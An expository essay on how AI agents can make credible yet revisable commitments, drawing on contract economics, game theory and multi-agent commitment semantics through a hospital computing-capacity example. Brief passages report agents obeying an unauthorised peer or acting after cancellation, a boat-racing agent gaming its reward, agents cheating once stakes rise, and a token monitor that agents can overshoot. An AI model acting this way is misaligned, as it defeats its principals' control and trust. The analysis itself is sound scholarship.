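# Revisable commitments between AI agents for contingencies nobody foresaw

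## Background: how AI agents can bind themselves

A commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future actions so that others can rely on them. People make commitments by signing contracts, posting bonds or giving their word in front of witnesses. AI agents are programs that buy, sell, schedule and negotiate for a person or organisation (their principal). Like people, they need to make commitments because a partner who must spend money or turn down other offers today wants to know what they will do next month. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to keep it.

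No promise can list every event that might bear on it. In economics, an incomplete contract is an agreement that omits, or handles badly, some events that can occur. The hardest of these to provide for are unforeseen contingencies, events that at least one party had not conceived of when it committed. A revisable commitment includes a procedure for changing, suspending or ending it when such an event occurs. Contract economics, treaty design and computer science all offer such procedures, but a dishonest partner can exploit each of them.

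### Why an agent would give up options

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version in which two people each own a cap and would each prefer the other's. The same structure fits two AI agents, A and B, that each control an hour on a different machine. Each agent values its own hour at 1 and the other's at 2. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hand over its hour or keep it. Each pair of payoffs below lists A's first.

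| | B hands over | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by keeping. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B hands over, and 1 instead of 0 if B keeps. The same is true for B, so both keep and each gets 1, when a swap would have given each 2. Mutual keeping is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Moving from there to the swap would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither agent can make that change alone.

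Taking turns does not help by itself. Suppose A moves first and B sees what A did. Backward induction, as Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define it in *Game Theory*, finds the best choice at the last move, then takes that choice as given when solving the move before it. B moves last. If A has given B its hour, B gets 3 by keeping its own hour and 2 by giving it up, so B keeps it. A can predict this, so A keeps its hour too. B therefore gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from a trade, because it is free to keep its hour. If B could visibly remove that option beforehand, A would hand over its hour and both would get 2. An agent can gain by restricting itself because the restriction changes what others do.

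Not every restriction works, though. If B bound itself to hand over its hour no matter what A did, A would keep both hours and B would get 0, so B's promise must depend on A's performance. A penalty on both agents also works. Suppose each promises to swap and forfeits an amount *f* if it keeps its hour. Keeping then yields 3 − *f* instead of 2 if the other agent hands over its hour, and 1 − *f* instead of 0 if the other agent keeps it. Any *f* above 1 therefore makes handing over the better choice in both columns of the table.

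Commitment can also win a contest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Both get 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A crash gives both 0. If each driver simply picks one move, the game has two Nash equilibria, each with one driver swerving, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must now choose between 1 and 0. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. A driver without a wheel also can't avoid an unforeseen obstacle, such as a fallen tree.

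### Where credibility comes from

An agent's announcement that it has given up an option means little unless something holds the agent to it. Courts do this today, but they act on the principal rather than the program, because software owns nothing a court could seize and the company that deployed it usually does. Courts need evidence, so they cannot enforce a term that depends on an unverifiable fact, which the parties may see but no enforcer can establish. Online marketplaces can penalise their members more quickly than courts can. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of eBay, which might penalise a seller who fails to ship the goods.

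Agents can also use escrow, in which the parties deposit money with a third party, who pays it out according to the agreed terms. On blockchains such as Ethereum, a short program can hold the deposit and release it without anyone having to make a further decision. The penalty *f* in the machine swap could be a deposit of this kind. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats such automatic devices as credible because outsiders can understand them completely. But the devices are also rigid. The essay's example is nuclear deterrence, where unforeseen details such as odd weather have led to mistaken near-launches. According to the essay, simple devices will probably suit threats better than trade, since most interesting contracts are too complicated for them to represent.

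Some developers already use a related device for language-model agents, a separate program that monitors the agent and stops it at a fixed limit. Ye and Tan (2026) use such a monitor in *Agent Contracts* because, they argue, ordinary sanctions do not work on an agent created for one task and then discarded. The monitor can count the tokens (units of text) a model has used only after each call to the model ends, so an agent can exceed its limit. In one trial, the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. Such a monitor can hold an agent to a promise not to do something, apart from the overshoot from one large call, but it cannot make an agent do something it has promised to do.

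Reputation works where the same parties expect to meet again, or where future partners can see the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a cartel of four firms. Each firm keeps to its production quota because the others would otherwise undercut it for long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating. This fails if the firms know when their dealings will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, which makes cheating safe in the round before it, and so on back to the start. It can also fail if the price falls because demand has dropped and the firms blame cheating, since they will start to retaliate and may never stop. An agent that stops performing for a good but unusual reason could likewise be mistaken for a cheat. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that a long record of small honest dealings doesn't prove much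 about large ones, because an agent that intends to cheat when the stakes are high has good reason to behave while they are low.

The idea that AI agents can inspect each other's source code or design is mostly a theoretical assumption. If B could read A's program and see that it hands over its hour whenever B does, they would not need a court, and theorists have studied a class of games in which programs read each other before acting. Anyone can now check a short escrow program this way, but language-model agents run on neural networks, and a copy of a network's weights does not show what the network will do in a situation nobody has tried. One commenter on the essay proposed a substitute in which two networks exchange copies and each tests the other in made-up scenarios, including one where the other has a chance to betray it. That might work for situations the tester thinks of, but it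 gives little assurance about events nobody has imagined. The essay also sketches a far more powerful system that would verify other agents' intentions, and networks of agents that vouch for one another, but both are still only proposals.

### A hospital reserves computing capacity

Suppose a hospital's agent reserves computing capacity from a supplier's agent from January to December. The supplier must run the hospital's scan-reading program on 100 processors every night, and the hospital pays 50,000 dollars a month. Both agents consider power cuts, late payment and hackers, and write terms for each. In May, engineers discover that when the program runs on this type of processor, traces of patients' records appear in the results of other customers' programs. Neither agent had conceived of this possibility. Running the program now harms patients every night and exposes the supplier to claims,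 but the hospital still needs its scans read.

The supplier might not do what it promised, for any of four reasons. The two agents could renegotiate and agree on a new contract, perhaps for 60 isolated processors at 35,000 dollars a month. An escape clause would let the supplier suspend the service for up to 30 days after discovering a fault that endangers patient data. A paid exit would let it leave altogether by paying a decommitment penalty, which the contract fixes in advance at 150,000 dollars. Or the supplier could breach the contract by switching the program off without using any right to do so.

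| | Must the hospital agree? | What the supplier must show or pay | What becomes of the old duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | Yes | Whatever the two agents settle on | A new duty replaces it |
| Escape clause | No | A fault that meets the condition in the contract | It pauses, then resumes |
| Paid exit | No | 150,000 dollars, with no reason needed | It ends |
| Breach | No | Nothing at first; perhaps damages later | The supplier has violated it |

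An outsider who sees only idle processors on the first night of June cannot tell whether the supplier used a right to suspend the commitment, used a right to pay and exit, or used neither and breached it.

Suppose the market price of processors has also doubled since January, a risk that both agents had in mind. The supplier would now gain by leaving the contract even if there were no leak, and the hospital's agent cannot inspect the supplier's machines to check whether a reported leak is real. If the supplier can revise the contract on its own word, the hospital loses its protection against a price rise, which was much of the reason for reserving a year ahead. If nobody can revise it, the program runs every night until December and the records keep leaking, which neither party wants.

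### Creating, cancelling and releasing commitments

Researchers on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with interacting programs, faced this tension in the 1990s. In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings separated commitments, which are pledges, from conventions, which are general policies for when to reconsider a pledge and what to do then. Jennings wanted commitments to be fairly stable, since otherwise there is little point in making them, but not irrevocable. Under one sample convention, an agent drops a commitment if it has achieved the goal, the goal has become unattainable, or the motive for it has gone. The agent then informs the agents whose work depends on the commitment.

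Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than agents that often reconsidered them, although a more sophisticated convention became more valuable when the surroundings changed quickly. The hospital's leak would probably not set off any of the three triggers, because the machines still run, the scans still need reading and the fee still arrives.

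*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) gave commitments a notation that later work kept. C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*) means that a debtor *x* owes a creditor *y* the condition *p*, within a group *G* whose rules apply and which settles disputes. The debtor creates the commitment, discharges it by bringing about *p*, or cancels it as far as the rules allow. The creditor or the group can release the debtor. Two other operations transfer the duty to a new debtor or the claim to a new creditor. In an earlier version, Singh attached a cancellation clause to every commitment. Setting it to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, while "true" let the debtor cancel at will. Singh thought most interesting cases lay in between.

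*Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, describes a life cycle for commitments in which the effect of a cancellation depends on its timing. The supplier violates the commitment if it cancels after the hospital has done its part, but only terminates it by cancelling earlier. The life cycle also has a suspended state, which fits the escape clause. A renegotiation amounts to a release followed by a new commitment. Paid exit has no operation of its own, and the simplest way to express it is to make the promised condition "run the program or pay 150,000 dollars".

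Language-model agents do not reliably follow the rule about who may release them from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated company chat. The assistant promises a colleague that it will, for instance, book a room once the agenda is final, and then someone tells it not to. Without instructions on who may cancel, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when an unauthorised peer directly told it to. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite error, carrying out the promise in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled. It would acknowledge the cancellation and then act anyway a few turns later.

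A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a commitment largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but it did not stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises. Wei and colleagues found that a ledger in which the agent recorded its own commitments stopped the second error in four of the five models they tested with it. Revision by consent requires an agent both to know whose consent counts and to remember having received it.

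Current formats for agreements between such agents leave little room for revision once work has begun. Ye and Tan's contracts specify inputs, outputs, permitted skills, a resource budget, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. An active contract can end as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, but its life cycle has no state for suspension or amendment. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows the parties to negotiate the outcome and its terms while the commitment is still a request.

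## What makes a contingency unforeseen

The hospital's contract had no term for a processor that leaks patients' records, so it still required the supplier to run the program every night. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives a more everyday example. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Such gaps have several causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

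### Five reasons for a missing term

The table varies what the two agents knew in January. The leak in May is the same each time.

| Why the term is missing | What the agents knew in January | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The event seemed too unlikely | Both had read of such leaks and put the chance at 1 in 100,000 | A better estimate, if theirs was wrong |
| The term cost too much to write | Both knew of 40 kinds of processor fault, each needing its own terms on notice, isolation and price | Cheaper drafting |
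| They could not describe the event precisely | Both suspected that shared processors might expose data, but could not define which faults would count | A better definition, or someone to apply a vague one later |
| No enforcer could verify the event | Both could define the leak and would see it happen, but could prove it only by disclosing other customers' results | Evidence that a court could inspect |
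| They had never conceived of it | Nothing about leaks of this kind | A way to revise the contract in May |

In every row but the last, the agents could have given the leak a rough probability and allowed for it in the price. If they expected claims of 10 million dollars and put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss was 100 dollars, and leaving the term out was sensible. An agent that has never conceived of the leak can't make this calculation. By this test, the doubling of processor prices was foreseen, because both agents had it in mind as a risk.

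One party may foresee a contingency that the other doesn't. Suppose the supplier's engineers already knew about the leak in January and kept quiet. The leak was then unforeseen only by the hospital. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include such silence among the strategic reasons for gaps in contracts, since a party that raises a missing contingency may reveal something that makes the contract worth less to that party. The hospital's agent therefore can't assume that its partner is unaware of a contingency just because the partner hasn't mentioned it.

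A party can also suspect that a list is incomplete without imagining the missing item. The agents could have added "any other fault that endangers patient data" without thinking of this leak. The phrase would cover the leak, but someone would have to decide in May which faults qualify. Parties sometimes leave such gaps on purpose, expecting to know more later.

### Why small drafting costs leave contracts coarse

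Many parties to billion-dollar deals settle for vague phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care", which suggests that drafting costs are not the main obstacle to precision. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) offers an explanation that depends on when the parties pay for precision rather than how much they pay.

In their model, a buyer deals with a contractor who has private information and can choose any action on a continuous scale. The buyer first decides which actions it will be able to prove are different, and can fine the contractor if it proves a breach. Front-end costs, such as those of foreseeing events and drafting terms, arise before the contractor acts and apply to every distinction in the contract. Back-end costs, such as those of gathering proof, arise afterwards and depend on what the contractor did.

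Suppose the contract already names several levels of service, with a gap of width *t* between two neighbours, and the buyer considers adding a level in the middle. A contractor whose ideal level lies in the gap is at most about *t* away from an existing level. Near an optimum, the loss from a small error is roughly proportional to its square, so using the neighbouring level loses around *t*². The share of contractors with an ideal level in the gap is proportional to *t*, so the total gain from the new level is about *at*³ for some constant *a*. To enforce the new level, the buyer must distinguish each action above it from each action below it. The number of these pairs grows with *t*², so the enforcement cost is about *ct*².

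Adding the new level is worthwhile only if *at*³ exceeds *ct*², or equivalently if *t* is greater than *c*/*a*. With a scale of length 1, *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, the buyer stops adding levels once the gaps are about a hundredth of the scale, which gives roughly 100 levels. Cutting *c* to 0.001 allows about 1,000. Any positive front-end cost, however small, limits the contract to a finite number of levels, so the contract is coarse and each term covers many different actions.

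Corrao and colleagues' upper bound on the number of levels does not depend on how steeply the deal's value rises with the contractor's action, so a valuable contract can be as vague as a trivial one. But if the buyer faces only back-end costs, the best contract makes infinitely many distinctions, even when those costs are large. The buyer pays to verify only the actions that occur, and its contract influences which ones do, so the cost and benefit of further precision stay comparable in size.

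The buyer in this model knows the whole scale from the start, so the result explains why agents might leave out faults they know about, as in the table's second row. It does not cover faults they have never imagined.

### The argument that unforeseen events need not matter

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that even events nobody imagined need not limit what a contract can achieve. Parties care about an event only because it affects their payoffs, so they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details after the event happens.

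In their simplest illustration, a seller will later supply a good that nobody can yet describe. The right good will be worth *v* to the buyer, and any other good will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes, and the buyer either accepts it and pays *v* or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller has an incentive to describe the right good because the buyer would reject any other. If the parties want to divide the gains differently, one can pay the other a fixed sum at the start.

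The general argument needs more premises. Applied to the hospital, they are:

1. In January, both agents can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs and to how their investments will change them. They might expect some service to be worth 80,000 dollars a month to the hospital and to cost the supplier 30,000, without knowing what it will be.
2. By May, both know what has happened and what each option is worth to each side.
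3. They can then describe the options, and a court can check whether an option is feasible. The court need not know what it is worth.
4. At least one fallback, such as no service, is describable in January and always available.
5. Both agents are rational, expect each other to stay rational at every later step, and can pay the necessary fines.
6. They can bind themselves not to renegotiate.
7. The contract does not need to treat two events differently if both events leave the agents with the same preferences over the options.

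Maskin and Tirole took the first premise from the theory they were criticising. Economists who blamed gaps in contracts on unforeseeable events also assumed that the parties invested rationally, which requires them to weigh the payoffs their investments might bring. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) discusses this tension between assuming that parties are rational and assuming that contingencies are too costly to foresee or describe.

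Getting the agents to report their payoffs honestly in May is harder. In Maskin and Tirole's scheme, the supplier announces the available options and what each is worth to both sides, and a rule agreed in January then determines the option and the price. Suppose 60 isolated processors would cost the supplier 20,000 dollars a month, but it announces 30,000 to get a better price. The hospital can challenge the figure, in which case the supplier must immediately pay the hospital a fine of, say, 1 million dollars. The supplier then chooses between providing the service for nothing and paying 25,000 to avoid providing it. Since its true cost is 20,000, it prefers to provide the service, which shows that it lied. If the cost had been 30,000, it would have preferred to pay the 25,000, and the hospital would have owed 2 million to a third party for a false challenge.

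Other challenges apply when the supplier omits a feasible option or misstates the hospital's payoffs. Rational agents foresee all of these challenges, so the supplier tells the truth and the hospital has nothing to challenge. Maskin and Tirole also show how to shorten the procedure. The supplier proposes one service and the hospital accepts it. They use the full scheme only if the hospital refuses.

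The seventh premise can fail, as another of their examples shows. A worker makes a widget that comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not. If the parties foresee this, they can pay for blue and protect the worker from bad luck with quality. If they don't, they can't get the information later by asking about payoffs, because the colour makes no difference to anyone's use of the widget. Pay must then depend on quality, and the worker bears the risk. Maskin and Tirole replied that the models they were criticising did not rely on cases like this.

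In the hospital's case, the weak point is the first premise. The argument could cover the leak, which neither agent had pictured, if both had allowed in January for some fault that might cost up to 10 million dollars, but not if the worst loss either had imagined was one month's fee. Maskin and Tirole use "unforeseen contingency" to mean an event whose physical form nobody can describe beforehand but whose effects on payoffs the parties have already considered. This definition covers only some of the events that nobody has conceived of. Only the two parties have a say in the scheme, so harm to patients counts only to the extent that the hospital or the supplier bears it.

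### What renegotiation and complexity do to the scheme

Most replies from economic theory target the sixth premise. The fines deter lying only if the agents expect to pay them. Once the hospital owes 2 million dollars to a third party, both agents would be better off cancelling the contract and sharing the money. The supplier might then gain by making a valid challenge fail, and the threat that kept it honest disappears.

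Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, and Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, combined this problem with complexity. In their models, only one of many possible goods is worth trading, and the parties learn which one only after they have invested. If they can always renegotiate, the contract only sets the starting point for bargaining. A supplier with the right to choose the service could name a cheap and useless one, and a hospital with that right could name an extravagantly expensive one. The other side would then have to pay to get the sensible service instead. As the number of possible goods grows, the advantage of even the best contract over no contract shrinks toward zero. The parties in these models foresee every payoff, so a contract can be useless even when the first premise holds.

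Maskin and Tirole proposed two solutions. In the first, the parties register the contract publicly and add a heavy penalty, payable to whichever of them produces evidence of a second agreement. Any secret renegotiation then becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party gains by informing on the other. The second solution replaces the fine to the third party with a gamble between the two agents. Suppose the hospital faces an even chance of paying the supplier $1 million or receiving $1 million from it. A supplier that cares only about the average outcome values this gamble at zero, so it gains nothing from making a valid challenge fail. A hospital that dislikes risk still wants to avoid the gamble, which discourages false challenges.

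The gamble has no effect in Hart and Moore's and Segal's models because both assume that neither side minds risk. It would also have no effect on an AI agent instructed only to maximise expected money. The proof also allows unlimited stakes, but an agent with a spending limit could not offer a large enough gamble. The registered contract looks more practical for software because an escrow program can block amendments, but it would then block useful ones too.

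### What people do with the scheme

The fifth premise can be tested experimentally. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, had students at the University of Melbourne play a simplified version. In each of ten rounds, a seller met a new buyer and chose how much effort to put into a good. Low effort cost the seller 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, while high effort cost 120 and produced one worth 260. Both saw the true value, and the buyer then announced a value between 100 and 300, which set the price.

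The seller could accept that price or challenge the announcement. If the seller challenged, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and was offered the good at 5 above the announced value. If the buyer accepted, the seller received the new price plus the 250. If the buyer refused, there was no sale and the seller also paid 250. In theory, sellers should choose high effort, buyers should announce 260, nobody should need to challenge, and each side should earn 70.

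Sellers chose high effort in only 260 of 460 pairings. After high effort, 38% of buyers told the truth and 54% understated the value by up to 60. Sellers challenged fewer than 30% of these small lies. When they did challenge a lie after high effort, the buyer refused the new offer in 43 of 52 cases. The average pair earned 7, compared with a predicted 140 with the scheme and 90 without it. In ten further rounds, players could opt out beforehand, and at least one player opted out in 65% of pairs.

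A buyer might announce a value of 240 for a good worth 260. If the seller challenges, the buyer has to pay the fine either way, and can then buy the good for 245. Refusing costs the buyer 15 but leaves the seller 745 worse off, so a buyer willing to give up about 2 cents to cost the seller a dollar would refuse. Most sellers expected refusals and let small lies pass, and most buyers expected them to. Fehr and colleagues tried a smaller fine, but buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies. In another experiment, *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues also found that such schemes often fail to produce the truth, even when both sides know the good's value.

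Better design can help. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) built retaliation into the theory and reported high rates of truth-telling with a new scheme. They designed the scheme so that sellers would feel wronged in exactly the cases where they should challenge (*Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, 2021). An AI agent that cared only about money would accept the offer at 245 and not retaliate. The original scheme would still fail if the seller's agent doubted this, because a refused challenge costs it 250.

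### What to believe about a possibility that is new

Suppose the agents have no such scheme and learn in May that processors can leak. Each must now decide how likely a leak is and which other beliefs to change. Coming to conceive of a possibility one had not thought of is called awareness growth. Ordinary Bayesian updating applies to possibilities the agent already knows about. It sets the new probability of a hypothesis H, given evidence E, to P(H and E)/P(E). An agent that had never conceived of the leak gave it no probability in January, not even zero, so this formula cannot give the leak a new probability in May.

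*"Reverse Bayesianism"* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposed a rule for such cases. When a new possibility appears, the old ones lose some probability to it, but the ratios between them stay fixed. Suppose the supplier's agent had put 80% on a normal year, 15% on a serious power failure and 5% on a serious hack, treating these as the only possibilities. If it now assigns 10% to a leak, the others fall to 72%, 13.5% and 4.5%, so a power failure is still three times as likely as a hack. If engineers later rule out a leak, ordinary updating restores the original figures, which is why the rule counts as Bayesianism in reverse. The rule does not determine the 10%, so two agents with identical beliefs in January could both follow it and still disagree about the probability of a leak in May.

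In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argued that becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change the relative probabilities of those you had already considered. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests a possibility you had not thought of, that they may be planning you a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to their simply being good friends.

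The hospital's agent could face the same situation when it finds the processors idle in June. Suppose it had thought the supplier was 80% likely to be honest, and that a dishonest supplier would stop work with probability 36% and an honest one with probability 1%. The idle processors then make dishonesty nine times as likely as honesty, since 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Now the agent learns that a processor can leak records, which would give an honest supplier a reason to stop. If this raises the probability that an honest supplier would stop from 1% to 11%, honesty becomes more likely than dishonesty, since 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088. An agent that kept the old ratio would still treat the supplier as probably dishonest.

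A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that an honest supplier stopping because of a leak is an entirely new possibility, and that the relative probabilities of the narrower old ones have not changed. This reply is harder to make for another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples. You wonder whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, then realise that the difficulty of its language also matters. You expect the cinema's owner to prefer simple language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. Here the new distinction only divides possibilities you already had. It is therefore safer to treat reverse Bayesianism as a default for cases where the new possibility doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the old ones. The agent still has to judge whether it is in such a case, and that judgement also affects which commitments it should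 keep.

### What longer lists can do

AI agents could search thousands of past disputes and write a term for each kind of event they find. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, expects language models to lower drafting costs, though he doubts that data logs or a model's explanations would meet legal standards of proof. Cheaper drafting helps with events that seemed too unlikely or too costly to include. In Corrao and colleagues' model, it raises the number of distinctions worth making, but that number stays finite as long as drafting costs anything. The right response to an event can also depend on what else has happened. A leak may call for a different response if prices have doubled and a second supplier has just closed, and forty such yes-or-no conditions produce about 1.1 trillion combinations.

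A longer list helps less with the other gaps. It gives a court no more access to the supplier's machines, and an agent can't tell from the list which events are missing. If both agents run on the same model, they may well overlook the same events. If one agent can imagine many more contingencies than the other, it has more chances to keep quiet about one that favours it.

Capable agents can also bring about events that nobody planned for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded with points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. A supplier's agent searching for the cheapest way to satisfy its contract could find similar shortcuts after both sides had listed the contingencies they foresaw. Better foresight should make unforeseen contingencies rarer, but agents will still need a way to revise their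 commitments when such contingencies occur.

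## Renegotiation and the hold-up problem

Renegotiation needs little foresight. The hospital and the supplier could agree on new terms in May without having imagined the leak in January. They only had to see, once the facts were known, that a different deal would suit them both.

Suppose the service is normally worth 80,000 dollars a month to the hospital and costs the supplier 30,000. At the agreed price of 50,000, the hospital gains 30,000 and the supplier gains 20,000. In May, the leak adds 40,000 a month in expected claims to the supplier's costs, so the supplier now loses 20,000. Moving the program to 60 isolated processors would give the hospital a service worth 70,000 and cost the supplier 20,000. Their combined gain would then be 50,000 a month, compared with 10,000 under the old terms. At a price of 35,000, the hospital would be 5,000 a month better off than if they kept the old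 terms, and the supplier 35,000.

Any price between 0 and 40,000 would be a Pareto improvement, so the facts do not determine which one the hospital and the supplier will choose. If the hospital can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer close to 0. If the supplier can make one, it will ask for close to 40,000. Economists describe this as a difference in bargaining power.

An agent has a reason to avoid anything it expects will weaken its bargaining position later. In the hold-up problem, it may refuse to spend money on something that only one partner can use, because that partner could then force worse terms on it.

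### The hold-up game

Suppose the hospital also wants to buy a machine from the supplier. All amounts from here on are in thousands of dollars. A standard machine is worth 10 to the hospital. Before the sale, the supplier can spend 8 to adapt it to the hospital's scanners, which makes it worth 22 to the hospital. Nobody else wants the machine in either form, and the supplier can't recover the 8. Both sides can see whether the supplier has adapted the machine, but no court can verify it, so a contract can't pay for the adaptation directly.

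Adapting the machine costs 8 and adds 12 to its value. After that cost, the two sides would have 14 to share with an adapted machine and 10 with a standard one. Backward induction shows whether the supplier will adapt the machine under each of four arrangements.

With no contract, the hospital sees what the supplier did and then names a price, which the supplier accepts or rejects. A supplier that has adapted the machine has already spent the 8, so it ends up at −8 whether it accepts or rejects an offer of 0, and it has no reason to refuse. (If it would refuse 0, the hospital can offer 1.) The hospital therefore offers next to nothing for either machine, and the supplier foresees this and doesn't adapt.

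A fixed price of 15, with a sale guaranteed, removes the supplier's fear of a low offer but also its reason to adapt. The supplier gets 15 − 8 = 7 if it adapts and 15 if it doesn't, so it wouldn't adapt. The hospital would be paying 15 for a machine worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

An option gives the hospital the right, but not the duty, to buy at 15. If the option is binding, meaning no sale can take place on other terms, the hospital buys an adapted machine (22 − 15 = 7) and declines a standard one (10 − 15 = −5). The supplier gets 7 by adapting and 0 by not adapting, so it adapts.

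The renegotiable option differs only in letting a hospital that declines to buy at 15 offer its own price. If the supplier has adapted the machine, the hospital can pay 15 and gain 7, or decline, offer 0 and gain 22. It therefore declines, which leaves the supplier in the same position as without a contract, so the supplier doesn't adapt.

| | Payoffs if the supplier adapts (supplier, hospital) | Payoffs if it doesn't | Predicted result |
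|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | Standard machine, 10 to share |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7, 7 | 15, −5 | No contract signed, nothing to share |
| Binding option at 15 | 7, 7 | 0, 0 | Adapted machine, 14 to share |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | −8, 22 | 0, 10 | Standard machine, 10 to share |

The binding option works because of a threat that would hurt both sides. If the hospital declined an adapted machine, both would want to trade at some other price, but the rule against renegotiation would stop them. Somebody has to enforce that rule against the wishes of both parties, and Maskin and Tirole's scheme of fines had the same difficulty.

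The prediction for the renegotiable option also depends on the option lapsing as soon as the hospital declines it. If the hospital could instead make its low offer first and still buy at 15 after a refusal, the supplier would refuse anything below 15 for an adapted machine, knowing that the hospital would rather pay 15 and gain 7 than go without. The supplier would not expect the hospital to pay 15 for a standard machine, so adapting would again earn it 7, even though the two sides were free to agree on another price. Lyon and Rasmusen (2004), in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, likewise argue that much depends on how a model treats a buyer's threat to do something wasteful, and that a buyer's option can be enough to protect investment.

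Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, goes further with an option that never expires. One party, say the hospital, can name the good and the price after the investment. The supplier can then trade on those terms at any time or hold out for a new contract. When bargaining has no deadline, trading at once and holding out can both be equilibria. The supplier has a reason to invest if both sides expect it to get the better outcome only after it has invested properly. The contract need not describe the good in advance, which makes it attractive for events nobody foresaw. But Evans shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. Two agents from different developers might not share the expectations that sustain it, and some cases also require one party to post a bond.

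### When a renegotiable contract protects investment

In the hold-up game, the supplier spends money and the hospital gets a better machine. *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) calls this kind of spending, which raises the partner's value, "cooperative investment", and calls spending that lowers the investor's own costs "self investment". Renegotiation does much less damage to self investment than to cooperative investment.

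Suppose a machine is always worth 22 to the hospital and costs the supplier 12 to build. The supplier can spend 6 on tools that cut the building cost to 2, a net saving of 4. Without a contract, a hospital that makes the final offer will pay only the building cost, whether that is 12 or 2, so the supplier would lose the 6 it spent on tools. If a contract gives the supplier the right to deliver the machine and collect 15, it earns 15 − 2 − 6 = 7 with the tools and 15 − 12 = 3 without them, so it buys the tools. The hospital may propose a lower price, but the supplier can refuse and deliver anyway. The tools therefore raise the supplier's threat point, which is what it gets if talks fail.

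Nöldeke and Schmidt proposed a contract like this in 1995. As Schmitz explains, the price must be lower if delivery is sometimes wasteful, because a supplier that could always deliver at a high price would invest too much. With the right price, the contract also works when the supplier invests in lowering its costs and the buyer invests in raising its benefits.

Their result assumes a bargaining procedure that gives the buyer all the gains from renegotiation. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, let the two sides share those gains and use an ordinary contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price. Suppose the contract is for 100 processors, and new cooling equipment would save the supplier 1 dollar per processor each night. The hospital is equally likely to need 150 processors in a busy month or 50 in a quiet one. The equipment therefore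 saves either 150 or 50 dollars a night, with an average of 100.

In a busy month, the supplier keeps the whole saving on the 100 contracted processors but must bargain over the other 50. If the two sides split the gains equally, it keeps 125 of the 150 dollars saved. Edlin and Reichelstein call the missing 25 dollars a holdup tax. In a quiet month, the supplier could insist on running all 100 processors, so the hospital must pay it to run only 50. The supplier can demand more for giving up the unwanted 50 when they would have been cheaper to run. It therefore gains 75 dollars from equipment that saves only 50, and the extra 25 is a "breach subsidy". The tax and the subsidy cancel out, so the supplier's average gain is 100 dollars, which is what the equipment is worth. In this example, any other constant split would give the same average, provided the contract names the average quantity needed.

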